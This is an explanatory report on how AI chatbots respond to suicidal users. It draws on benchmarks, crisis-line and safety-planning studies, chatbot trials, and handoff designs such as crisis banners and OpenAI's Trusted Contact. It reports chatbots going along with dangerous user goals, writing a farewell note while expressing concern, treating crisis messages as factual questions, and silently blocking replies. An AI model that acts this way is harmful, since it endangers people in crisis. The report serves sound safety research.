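This looks much worse than the median model's 70.3% score for resources in DistressBench, probably because VERA-MH has stricter criteria. It marks chatbots down for giving resources in an overwhelming or badly targeted way, or for ignoring whatever stops the person from using them. For example, a chatbot that repeats 988 to someone who is afraid of the police would do badly even though it made a referral. A low score therefore means that models refer people poorly, not that they rarely mention help.

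Both tests found that models detect risk better than they connect people with help. This result is less likely to be a fluke because the tests used different conversations, rubrics and judges. However, both have the weakness of relying on invented users and on language models as judges. VERA-MH also scores only the chatbot's text, so it gives no credit for a crisis banner or a feature that connects the user to a counselor.

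### When the user doesn't say it

People often hint at suicidal thoughts before they state them, if they state them at all. Grin Lord, chief executive of Mpathic, said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that most people at risk show it over time, through subtle behavior that a human clinician would notice. Axios reported in May that models were getting better at obvious crises, and that the harder problem was getting them to stop being agreeable when the user's goal was dangerous.

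*Between Help and Harm* reports a larger but simpler test, in which five models each answered about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets three times. About 40% of the messages indicated a crisis, most commonly suicidal ideation. A language model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

Average scores were high, between 4.5 and 4.9, but the share of harmful replies varied greatly between models. For messages about suicidal ideation, the judge rated 0.35% of GPT-5-nano's replies as harmful and 6.4% of Grok 4 Fast's. For self-harm, Grok 4 Fast's rate was 17.5%, compared with 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini. DistressBench's lowest scores were also for self-harm without a wish to die. All five models in the earlier study are small, fast or outdated, so its rates are weak evidence of how current flagship models respond.

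The study's more lasting result is that all five models were more likely to give neutral, accurate answers to questions that sounded like requests for information, with little or no attempt to find out whether the person was safe. GPT-4o-mini, which also did the study's labeling, could classify a message as a sign of crisis when instructed to look for one, yet answer the same message as an ordinary factual question without that instruction.

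Some of these messages are ambiguous. The researchers gave the models each question with no history, so it could have come from a nursing student, a worried parent or someone in danger. Asking a brief question back would often be sensible, but a chatbot that did this whenever someone asked about medicines would soon annoy most of its users.

Much simpler failures were the main concern as recently as 2025, as two studies from that year show. McBain's team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. According to HealthDay, none of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots, including mental health apps, and none met the study's full criteria for an adequate response to rising suicide risk. Developers have since replaced the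 general-purpose models in both studies several times.

### Missing skill or chosen behavior

A model lacks a skill if it cannot do something even with clear instructions. "Chosen behavior" here means that the model can do something, but its training, instructions or surrounding software lead it not to, whether or not the developer intended this. What training in crisis intervention would have to achieve depends on which of the two applies.

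Whether a model states its limits and names a suitable crisis service seems to be mostly a design choice. For each behavior, at least one model on the market does it far more often than the median model, and most models can identify the reply that does it. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern outside crisis care. In *Curbside Chatbots*, they gave 41 models the same psychiatric cases in the words of a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models answered the clinician like a colleague and gave the other two simpler, more hedged advice. How much of their knowledge these models included in a reply depended on who seemed to be asking. Instructions can have a similar effect, as Anthropic's results with and without its system prompt showed.

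Some failures have nothing to do with a model's knowledge or counseling skill. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply 7.5% of the time, apparently because a filter blocked it. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, so users of Anthropic's app may never encounter it. The filter blocked 34% of replies to users whose agitation was escalating, but under 1% of replies about suicidal ideation or suicide planning. Across all subjects, however, it blocked replies more often when the user was planning something than when the user was only thinking about it, so it was at least somewhat sensitive to danger.

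Reducing distress falls in between. The best model's score of 74.6% shows that the median of 46% is not a technical limit, but even that model missed about a quarter of what clinicians asked for. A further experiment used cases in which a model had preferred the clinician's reply to its own and correctly identified what its own lacked. Even with that explanation in front of it, the model's new reply met the missed criterion only 53% of the time.

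The skills that current models most likely lack are reading indirect signs and judging when a story is about its author. Both require a model to connect remarks that seem harmless individually, while it is also working on another task. OpenAI has a separate system that combines warning signs from different conversations, which suggests that the company does not rely on the chat model alone to make these connections. Clinicians also find this difficult, even though they usually know their patients.

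When a chatbot expresses concern and writes the user's farewell note in the same reply, the problem is how it responds to a danger it has already recognized, so better detection would not help. The developer has to decide that the user's safety outweighs the request, and train the model to keep refusing even when the user asks a third time.

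## What trials show about whether chatbots help

Benchmarks measure whether a chatbot responds as clinicians would want it to. Studies of people are needed to find out whether users are safer afterwards. Human crisis services are the natural comparison, but there is less evidence that they work than their reputation suggests.

### Crisis lines

Researchers can't easily justify leaving a random half of suicidal callers unanswered, so most studies of crisis lines compare a caller's state at the start and end of the call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. Only two were randomized trials, and the reviewers rated 80% of the evidence at high risk of bias. Many studies left out the callers in the most immediate danger, and studies that tried to follow up with callers often couldn't reach a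 large share of them.

Callers often improve during a call, though estimates vary widely. In 100 taped calls to an Australian line for young people, suicidal thoughts decreased significantly from beginning to end, and 14% of callers were still suicidal when they hung up. Observers of 1,206 calls in Quebec saw much less change. The urgency of the caller's suicidal thoughts fell in 16% of calls, rose in 8% and stayed the same in 76%. The lowest level on their scale was suicidal thoughts without a plan, so callers who began there could not be rated as improved.

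Evidence on typed conversations, which are closer to what a chatbot offers, is weaker still. The reviewers found three studies of crisis chat and none of text messaging. One study examined 526 chat logs from the Netherlands and found that 20% of visitors seemed to feel better by the end and 33% did not. A more recent scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, covers seven text-based studies from only three countries.

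The stronger of the two randomized trials is also the closest human parallel to training chatbots. Madelyn Gould and her colleagues randomized the order in which centers in the US national network received ASIST, the suicide first aid workshop that many crisis-line volunteers take. Silent monitors then rated 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers' odds of becoming less suicidal during the call were 74% higher with an ASIST-trained counselor, and their odds of becoming more hopeful were 35% higher. Trained counselors explored callers' reasons for living more often than other counselors did, but were no more likely to ask about plans, intent or earlier attempts.

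So a short training course can change what happens in a conversation, at least when the helper is human. The trial can't show whether the callers were safer a week later.

Some of the same research shows how badly human helpers can do. Monitors of 1,431 calls to another American network in 2003 and 2004 found that helpers never asked half the callers about suicidal thoughts. About 16% of calls fell below minimum standards, and in four of them the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Twice, the researchers had to start a rescue themselves because the helper had not. These calls predate the current 988 policy, which requires counselors to ask about suicidal thoughts. But a comparison of chatbots with crisis lines should still use the calls people actually get, including the bad ones.

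Evidence about deaths is rarer. A study in *JAMA* in April 2026 used death records from 1999 onward to project how many young Americans would have died by suicide if the 988 number had not launched in July 2022. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between the launch and the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected. In the states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, deaths were 18.2% below the projection.

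Several comparisons support a real effect from the 988 hotline. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reported that the drop in deaths was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England, which had no comparable launch, saw no similar change. But deaths were also 10.6% below the projection in states where use grew least, so something besides the hotline was probably at work. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* gives the same caution. The study also can't isolate the effect of what counselors say, because it evaluates a short number, new funding and a larger network together.

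Simple comparisons of users with non-users are much less informative. In a Hong Kong study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated as the least biased of the 33, older people who had used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general, probably because people at higher risk are the ones who need a helpline. The same problem would affect any comparison of suicide rates between people who confide in chatbots and people who don't.

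### Safety planning

Safety planning has better evidence, mostly from adults in hospital emergency departments. In the best-known study, Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared 1,186 suicidal patients at five Veterans Affairs hospitals with 454 at four others. Patients in the first group wrote a safety plan with a clinician and received at least two follow-up calls, while the others received usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the safety-planning group and 5.3% of the usual-care group attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behavior. The safety-planning group's rate was a little over 40% lower, a difference of about one patient in every 44.

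*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a randomized trial, but nobody assigned patients or hospitals at random. Differences between the hospitals could therefore account for part of the result.

An earlier study of nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals had a similar weakness, because it compared patients treated in successive periods, first with usual care and later with extra screening, safety planning and phone calls over the following year. Brown University (2017), whose researchers led the study, reported that the full package lowered the relative risk of a new suicide attempt by 20%. About 23% of patients attempted suicide in the usual-care period and 18% in the final period.

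Nuij and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies of adults and found that patients who received safety planning had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior than those who did not (relative risk 0.57, uncertainty range 0.41 to 0.80). They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, so a safety plan may help someone get through a crisis without reducing their wish to die.

The results for young people are less encouraging. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found five studies of safety planning on its own, which together showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. With so few studies, and a moderate to high risk of bias in them, the review could easily have missed a benefit, but a developer can't assume that the adult results apply to a 15-year-old.

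These findings matter for the limited role because helping someone write a first safety plan is one of its six behaviors. In Stanley and colleagues' study, a clinician helped write the plan and someone phoned the patient afterwards. Patients in the eight-hospital study filled in the plan themselves, but they also received phone calls. *SAFETEL* (O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues, 2022), a British pilot trial, also paired the plan with calls. A chatbot that helps with the plan but never checks on the person provides one part of what these researchers tested, and their results can't show how much that part achieves alone.

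### What the chatbot trials tested

Supporters of AI therapy most often cite a trial of Therabot, a purpose-built mental-health chatbot developed at Dartmouth College (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). The researchers enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

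Depression improved much more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.85 to 0.90. Cohen's d is the difference between groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more in the Therabot group. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average.

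Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look good, because people who know they are waiting may expect no improvement and put off other steps. Staff also read the Therabot group's conversations, contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with supervision, which critics say general-purpose products lack. Dartmouth built Therabot and also paid for the study.

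Only one of the trials here tested a general-purpose chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) divided 147 adults into three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps toward a goal. Another talked to ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o, three times a week as if it were a therapist. The third used no chatbot.

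Both chatbot groups improved more than the third group on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27. The extra improvement was 2.7 points with ChatMind and 2.5 with ChatGPT, for effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44. Patients usually don't notice a change smaller than about 3.3 points. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression scale, an anxiety scale or a measure of well-being.

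The evidence for the ChatGPT result is particularly weak. The researchers had not planned to test the comparison with the control group, and they did not adjust it for the number of comparisons they made. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. In their main account of the results, the researchers report that 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, but they list 52% as dropouts in the paper's table of participants. ChatMind's parent company also owns the wellness app the researchers used to recruit some participants.

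The estimated difference between ChatGPT and ChatMind on the PHQ-9 was close to zero, but the trial was too small to establish that they are equally good. The range of uncertainty includes a moderate advantage for either one, so the result does not settle whether Insel is right to prefer purpose-built products.

Other trials tested whether people would accept a chatbot before testing whether it works. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Woebot app, one using a language model and one following scripted rules, among 160 adults for two weeks in late 2023. Users were about equally satisfied with both and felt a similar bond with them. The language model described users' problems back to them accurately 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version.

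Everyone who wrote the study worked for Woebot's maker, and they did not measure whether symptoms improved. They checked all 2,207 generated replies and found that none contained a diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language. But one reply, to a user who had said only that they were hungover, was slightly inappropriate because it suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories."

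*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study without a comparison group. It enrolled 42 Swiss university students through a counseling office, and 20 of them used the chatbot enough to be included in the analysis. Use peaked late at night and early in the morning, which supports the claim that chatbots are available when other help is not. Two of the four authors list Safespace's company among their affiliations.

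| Chatbot | Participants and length | Compared with | Effect on depression | Who was excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults, 4 weeks | Waiting list | Large (0.85–0.90) | People with active suicidality |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147 adults, 3 weeks | No chatbot, and each other | Moderate on one scale (0.47 and 0.44), not significant on another | People in psychiatric treatment |
| Woebot | 160 adults, 2 weeks | Scripted version | Not measured | People with suicidal plans or intent, or an attempt in the past year |
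| Safespace | 42 students, 2–4 weeks | Nothing | Not tested | Anyone reporting thoughts of self-harm, and students whom counselors considered high-risk |

Meta-analyses add only limited evidence about generative chatbots. Kuta and colleagues point out that earlier ones found that chatbots reduce depression, but mixed language models with older systems that pick replies from a script. A 2025 meta-analysis of young people included only three studies of generative chatbots. The newer trials also tested dated chatbots. Woebot used a model from before ChatGPT, and Safespace mostly used an early version of GPT-4, so current models may do better or worse with the same participants.

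### From a lower depression score to a safer night

Even if a future trial fixed all these problems and showed that ChatGPT eases depression over a month, it would not show that ChatGPT keeps a suicidal person safe during a crisis.

The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. Eight of its nine questions concern mood, sleep, energy, appetite and other symptoms, and one concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. Someone's score can improve by several points because they are sleeping and eating better, even if they still think about suicide every evening. A crisis intervention has to reduce suicidal intent and access to lethal means within an hour or two. Both can change quickly while the depression stays the same.

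Research on safety planning shows that a treatment can improve one of these outcomes without clearly improving another. Safety planning reduced suicidal behavior in adults but had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. A treatment could also ease someone's symptoms over several weeks but give them nothing to use in a crisis.

The results also come from people who were unlikely to need crisis intervention. Three of the four studies in the table screened out people at higher risk of suicide. The fourth had no specific rule about suicidal thoughts but excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, partly to protect participants from distress. Such exclusions are a reasonable precaution for an untested product, and ethics committees often insist on something like them.

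The products were also designed to take over from the language model in a crisis. Woebot's software checked every message for signs of danger, and if it found any, it offered helplines and kept the message from the model. Safespace suspended the model's replies and showed an emergency message that university counselors had helped to write. ChatMind redirected users to national helplines. These trials therefore show how a language model handles stress, low mood and negative thoughts, but they don't show whether a hard stop is worse than a trained reply in a crisis, because none of them tested a trained reply.

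A trial that finds no effect on depression also doesn't show that a chatbot would be useless in a crisis. Crisis lines don't cure depression, and few people would close them for that reason. A chatbot that did nothing for depression over three weeks might still help someone in crisis wake a roommate for support at one in the morning.

### What "no adverse events" means

Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, and Campellone and colleagues reported no serious adverse events. These results don't establish that the chatbots were safe. If none of the *n* people in a trial experience a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence.

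This upper limit is 2.9% for the 104 people whom Kuta and colleagues assigned to a chatbot. It rises to 4.7% if we count only the 64 who completed the final survey, and people who came to harm may have been less likely to complete it. The limit is 3.7% for the 81 people using Woebot's language model. These figures don't apply to suicidal users, because the trials mostly excluded them.

A much rarer harm could still affect many users of a general-purpose chatbot. If one user in 100,000 came to serious harm because of the chatbot, that would be 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but a trial with a hundred participants would almost certainly miss it. A small trial would also miss the benefit of a chatbot that prevented one suicide attempt for every 100,000 users. Detecting either effect would require a far larger trial than any of these.

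### Trials with people in acute crisis

None of the chatbot trials above tested a language model with people in acute suicidal crisis. The closest study is a pilot by Dimeff and colleagues (2021), who gave a tablet app called Jaspr Health to acutely suicidal adults in emergency departments. A digital guide led them through a safety plan, coping skills and videos of people who had survived similar crises. Of 31 patients, 14 used the app and 17 received usual care. Patients who used the app received more of the recommended help and became less agitated.

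The pilot shows that researchers can test software with acutely suicidal people without leaving them unprotected, because hospital staff were close by. But the guide followed material that experts had prepared, so it could not improvise a harmful answer as a language model can. Someone using ChatGPT alone at home has neither the prepared material nor the staff nearby. The study was also small, and its lead author worked for the company that developed the app.

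In January 2026, Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced that "virtual, text-based crisis response planning" had helped teenagers with suicidal thoughts in a pilot. In crisis response planning, which resembles safety planning, a helper asks what led up to the crisis, and the person then writes a short plan that includes their reasons for living. The announcement repeatedly calls one version "chat-based" but does not say whether a person or a chatbot typed the replies.

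In Ohio State University's *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, a trained human therapist and a teenager typed to each other in the chat window of a telehealth service. The trial's registry entry, which mentions no AI, describes a session of 30 to 60 minutes in which the teenager filled in the plan on a shared whiteboard.

The original paper is also more cautious than the announcement. *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth* (Gorka, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 adolescents randomly assigned to the chat version, the same session in person, or a control session in which they completed a safety plan worksheet on their own. Two weeks later, about 40% reported no suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. Severity scores for suicidal thoughts fell in the chat and control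 groups but not in the in-person group.

With about 17 teenagers in each group, that difference may be due to chance. Every participant also received some form of help and joined the study soon after having suicidal thoughts, when many people would improve anyway. Supporters of a limited role can still cite the pilot because it suggests that suicidal teenagers will make a crisis plan by typing and may be comfortable doing so, but it is not evidence that a machine can replace a therapist.

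Some developers do enroll people at high risk. *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth* (Bryan, 2026) tested an app made specifically to reduce suicidal thoughts. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't separate the app's effect from ordinary recovery. But it is another sign that excluding suicidal people is a choice, and that trial designers can include them once suitable safeguards are in place.

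Without trials, supporters often rely on testimony. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Some of those 30 people may be right, but nobody can tell from the survey how many would have recovered without Replika.

### Dependence, loneliness and other people

A chatbot could help someone in the short term but leave them worse off over time by becoming their only confidant. The largest early experiment on this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. They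 measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Critics usually quote this result, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much to talk beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ordinary use makes people lonelier than they would otherwise be.

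In the randomized comparisons, personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but also with less dependence and less problematic use. Giving the chatbot a voice seemed to help with moderate use, but the advantage faded with heavy use. If these results hold, a rule that keeps chatbots away from personal subjects would not necessarily prevent dependence.

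OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined automated analysis of conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. That group probably includes many of the people discussed here, and they could be doing badly even if the average over all users looked harmless.

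A later experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), included the missing control group. It assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships overall, though people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. These results are somewhat reassuring about brief daily use by ordinary adults, but they provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

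The treatment trials were poorly suited to detecting whether chatbots replace professional care. Kuta and colleagues admitted only people who were not in psychiatric treatment, so nobody could leave a therapist for the chatbot during the study. They also did not ask participants to avoid starting therapy. In the Safespace study, some students liked using the chatbot to reflect between counseling sessions, which suggests that it can add to human help when a counselor has introduced it. Most people who confide in ChatGPT were not introduced to it by a counselor. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most participants said that AI had replaced some care.

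General loneliness is also an indirect measure of what worries Sophie Rottenberg's mother. Someone can see friends every week, report little loneliness, and tell only a chatbot that they want to die. To test the mother's theory, researchers would have to follow people with suicidal thoughts and record whether and how soon they told another person, which none of these experiments did.

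## Handing over to people: designs and results

The simplest way to hand a user over to people is to show a phone number, and the most demanding is to have clinicians follow the conversations and call the user. Between these, companies have tried guided safety plans, alerts to a friend and review by their own staff. The more a human does, the more help the user may get, but the more harm a false alarm does. Someone can dismiss a needless banner in a second, but a needless alert to their mother may make them stop confiding in the chatbot.

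### Crisis numbers and banners

A separate classifier triggers Claude's crisis banner, which can also appear in conversations about emotional distress, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. ThroughLine, which maintains a global directory of verified helplines, supplies the numbers for the user's location. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is reasonable because an unneeded banner does little harm. After appearing, the banner doesn't return for about two hours. If the conversation becomes more dangerous in that time, the referral depends on what Claude itself writes.

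Google changed how Gemini refers users to crisis support in April 2026. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "one-touch" interface that appears when a conversation indicates a potential crisis. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, reported that users can use it to call, text or chat with the hotline, or to visit its website. Once a user has engaged with the interface, it stays on screen as the conversation continues. This suggests that Google no longer relies on the policy Saltz and Leibowicz described in February, a redirect that ends the exchange.

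A banner helps only if it appears at the right moment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a tool for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported that the tool was less likely to refer users to 988 when they described a specific plan to harm themselves than when they gave no details. A crisis worker would want people with a specific plan to be referred more often. OpenAI may have fixed the fault since the researchers published in February, but the finding shows that a safeguard can miss the people in most danger.

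### Whether people use the number

Thomas Insel wrote in MindSite News that there is little evidence that showing someone the 988 number is an effective intervention. The most informative trial comes from Koko, then a company that ran an anonymous peer-support network where users posted about stressful situations and helped each other think about them differently.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied people who joined Koko in August and September 2017. A classifier read each post, and three human moderators reviewed any post whose classification was uncertain. The system identified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis and showed all of them a list of crisis services. Koko had already assigned each user at random to one of two versions of the app. One version let users carry on after seeing the list, while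 the other asked how likely they were to use the list.

Only 22% said "very likely." The app showed the rest a menu of reasons for not using crisis services, and they could choose more than one:

- 53% just wanted to chat;
- 43% didn't want anyone to call the police;
- 31% thought their thoughts were too intense;
- 20% didn't trust professionals;
- 14% didn't have a phone.

When users tapped a reason, they saw a few sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception. For example, someone afraid of the police read that helplines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases.

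The app began following up five hours later. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the other group. That is one more person trying a service for every 11 who got the questions. But 59% of participants never replied. If none of them tried a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

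It is unclear how many people called a helpline, because Jaroszewski and colleagues relied on users' own reports and did not check them against helpline records. Only about 5% of those who replied in either group named a suicide hotline. More named a text line (18.5% with the questions and 14.4% without), and slightly more said they had used something the researchers could not identify (20.3% and 17.4%). The headline figure of 48.9% therefore doesn't measure how many people phoned a crisis service. Insel also suspects that far fewer people call a crisis service than say they will.

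The trial can't show which part of the intervention worked. Asking people whether they would use a service may by itself have prompted some to use it, and which barriers they read about made no detectable difference. One of the three authors co-founded Koko and also worked on a later randomized test. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on social media because researchers knew little about whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them.

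Still, the Koko trial is encouraging for the limited role. A few automated sentences seem to have persuaded some reluctant people to seek help, and developers can train a chatbot to ask people what is stopping them. A language model could also respond to reasons that aren't on a menu of five, though it would take another trial to find out whether it does better than the menu.

### A safety plan outside the conversation

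Claude's banner can also link to a safety-planning tool from Koko, which is now a nonprofit. The tool takes about five minutes, goes one step at a time and requires no account. Anthropic recommends that users make the plan when they feel a little steadier. It directs anyone in crisis to a helpline first, and suggests filling in the plan while waiting for someone to answer.

Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to Koko or to the helplines. This protects the user's privacy, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining what is wrong has to start again, which a warm handoff is supposed to prevent. Nobody phones the user afterwards either, whereas the main adult studies of safety plans included follow-up calls.

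### Alerting someone the user has chosen

OpenAI's design brings in a person the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the optional feature on May 7. It works in five steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. The feature doesn't work until they do.
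3. If an automated system detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app notification.

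OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that only personal accounts have the feature, and that humans review a conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has warned the user. The user therefore knows about a possible alert before the contact does, and can still call the contact first. The user can also remove the contact at any time, presumably even during the review.

The alert says that the user recently discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to get in touch with them. It doesn't include the transcript or other details of the conversation. OpenAI's sample message also doesn't mention whether the user has a plan or means to act tonight, or exactly when the conversation took place. Leaving this out protects the user's privacy, but the contact has to find out how urgent the situation is.

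OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, then ask whether the person is thinking of doing something today or soon, and offer to call or text a crisis line together. Gatekeepers learn similar steps in a QPR course, but a trusted contact may be reading them for the first time while worried about someone. OpenAI tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, and it tells users not to rely on the feature alone, because the contact may be asleep or unable to reach them.

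Four months after the launch, users could easily have missed Trusted Contact. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account and saw no mention of the feature in the process. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone is struggling with suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

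A crisis is probably too late to suggest the feature, because the friend still has to see and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, the suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering it to all users before any emergency would be ideal. Ursula Whiteside found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she ran with colleagues, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

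These people were already in peer support groups and knew that contact with others could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, thinks people who have never confided in anyone may be more reluctant to sign up, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to burden or worry someone was the most common reason for choosing AI over a person. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who have already confided in someone, and it is still worth having because even they can find it hard to call someone at one in the morning.

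### How many conversations staff would have to read

When staff review flagged conversations, their workload depends mostly on how often the detector wrongly flags people who are not at risk. The error rates in this example are assumed, not taken from any company. Suppose that 0.15% of a million weekly users are at risk, the share in OpenAI's 2025 estimate. A detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

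| | One million weekly users | 1.2 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,500 | 1.8 million |
| At risk and flagged | 1,425 | 1.7 million |
| At risk and missed | 75 | 90,000 |
| Flagged by mistake | 9,985 | 12 million |
| All flags | 11,410 | 13.7 million |

Of the roughly 11,400 people flagged in each million, only 12.5% are at risk. At ChatGPT's size, staff would receive about 1,360 flags a minute. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 28,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week. Reviewing every flag within an hour would take more reviewers, because people don't have crises at an even rate.

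Better specificity would greatly reduce the number of false flags and the staff needed to review them. If the detector correctly ignored 99.9% of people who are not at risk, staff would receive about 2.9 million flags a week, 59% of them correct, and the company would need about 6,000 reviewers. Better sensitivity would reduce the number of at-risk users missed but barely change the workload.

OpenAI can limit reviewers' work by applying Trusted Contact only to people who sign up and by setting a high threshold for sending conversations to review. If 1% of users enrolled, the original error rates would produce about 137,000 flags a week, which would take about 285 reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could manage that, but the other 99% of users would not have this protection.

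Reviewers also can't be sure what someone will do from reading what they have written. A 2025 review of machine-learning tools for predicting suicide and self-harm found that they performed poorly and were no better than traditional risk scales (summarized in Scimex, 2025). For Trusted Contact, detecting that someone is talking about suicide is easier than deciding whether a friend should be told that night.

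In the Koko trial, even users' own denials that they were in crisis were a poor guide. Some flagged users said the system had made a mistake, but 41% of these users who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Either many of the denials or many of the reports of using a service were untrue.

### Transferring someone to a live counselor

Insel argues in MindSite News that chatbots should connect people to help instead of only advising them to get it. He suggests warm handoffs to crisis services and navigators who book appointments. Gemini's card makes it easier to reach a counselor, but the user still has to contact the counselor. In a full warm handoff, the chatbot would offer a transfer, pass on a summary if the user agreed, and stay in the conversation until a counselor replied.

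Crisis lines would need far more capacity to take these transfers. If 17% of ChatGPT's users are American, roughly the share Insel assumes, and the 0.15% rate still holds, about 306,000 Americans a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten accepted a transfer, crisis lines would receive about 30,600 extra contacts a week, or 17 times what WellSpace Health's center in Sacramento handled in 2024. Some of these people would have contacted a helpline anyway, but most of those who now confide in a chatbot probably would not.

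Google has committed $30 million over three years to help crisis hotlines around the world expand, according to Tolomia. Anthropic already warns Claude's users that they may have to wait for a helpline. Waiting could be especially harmful after a chatbot transfers someone, because a person who has finally agreed to talk to a human may take the silence as another rejection.

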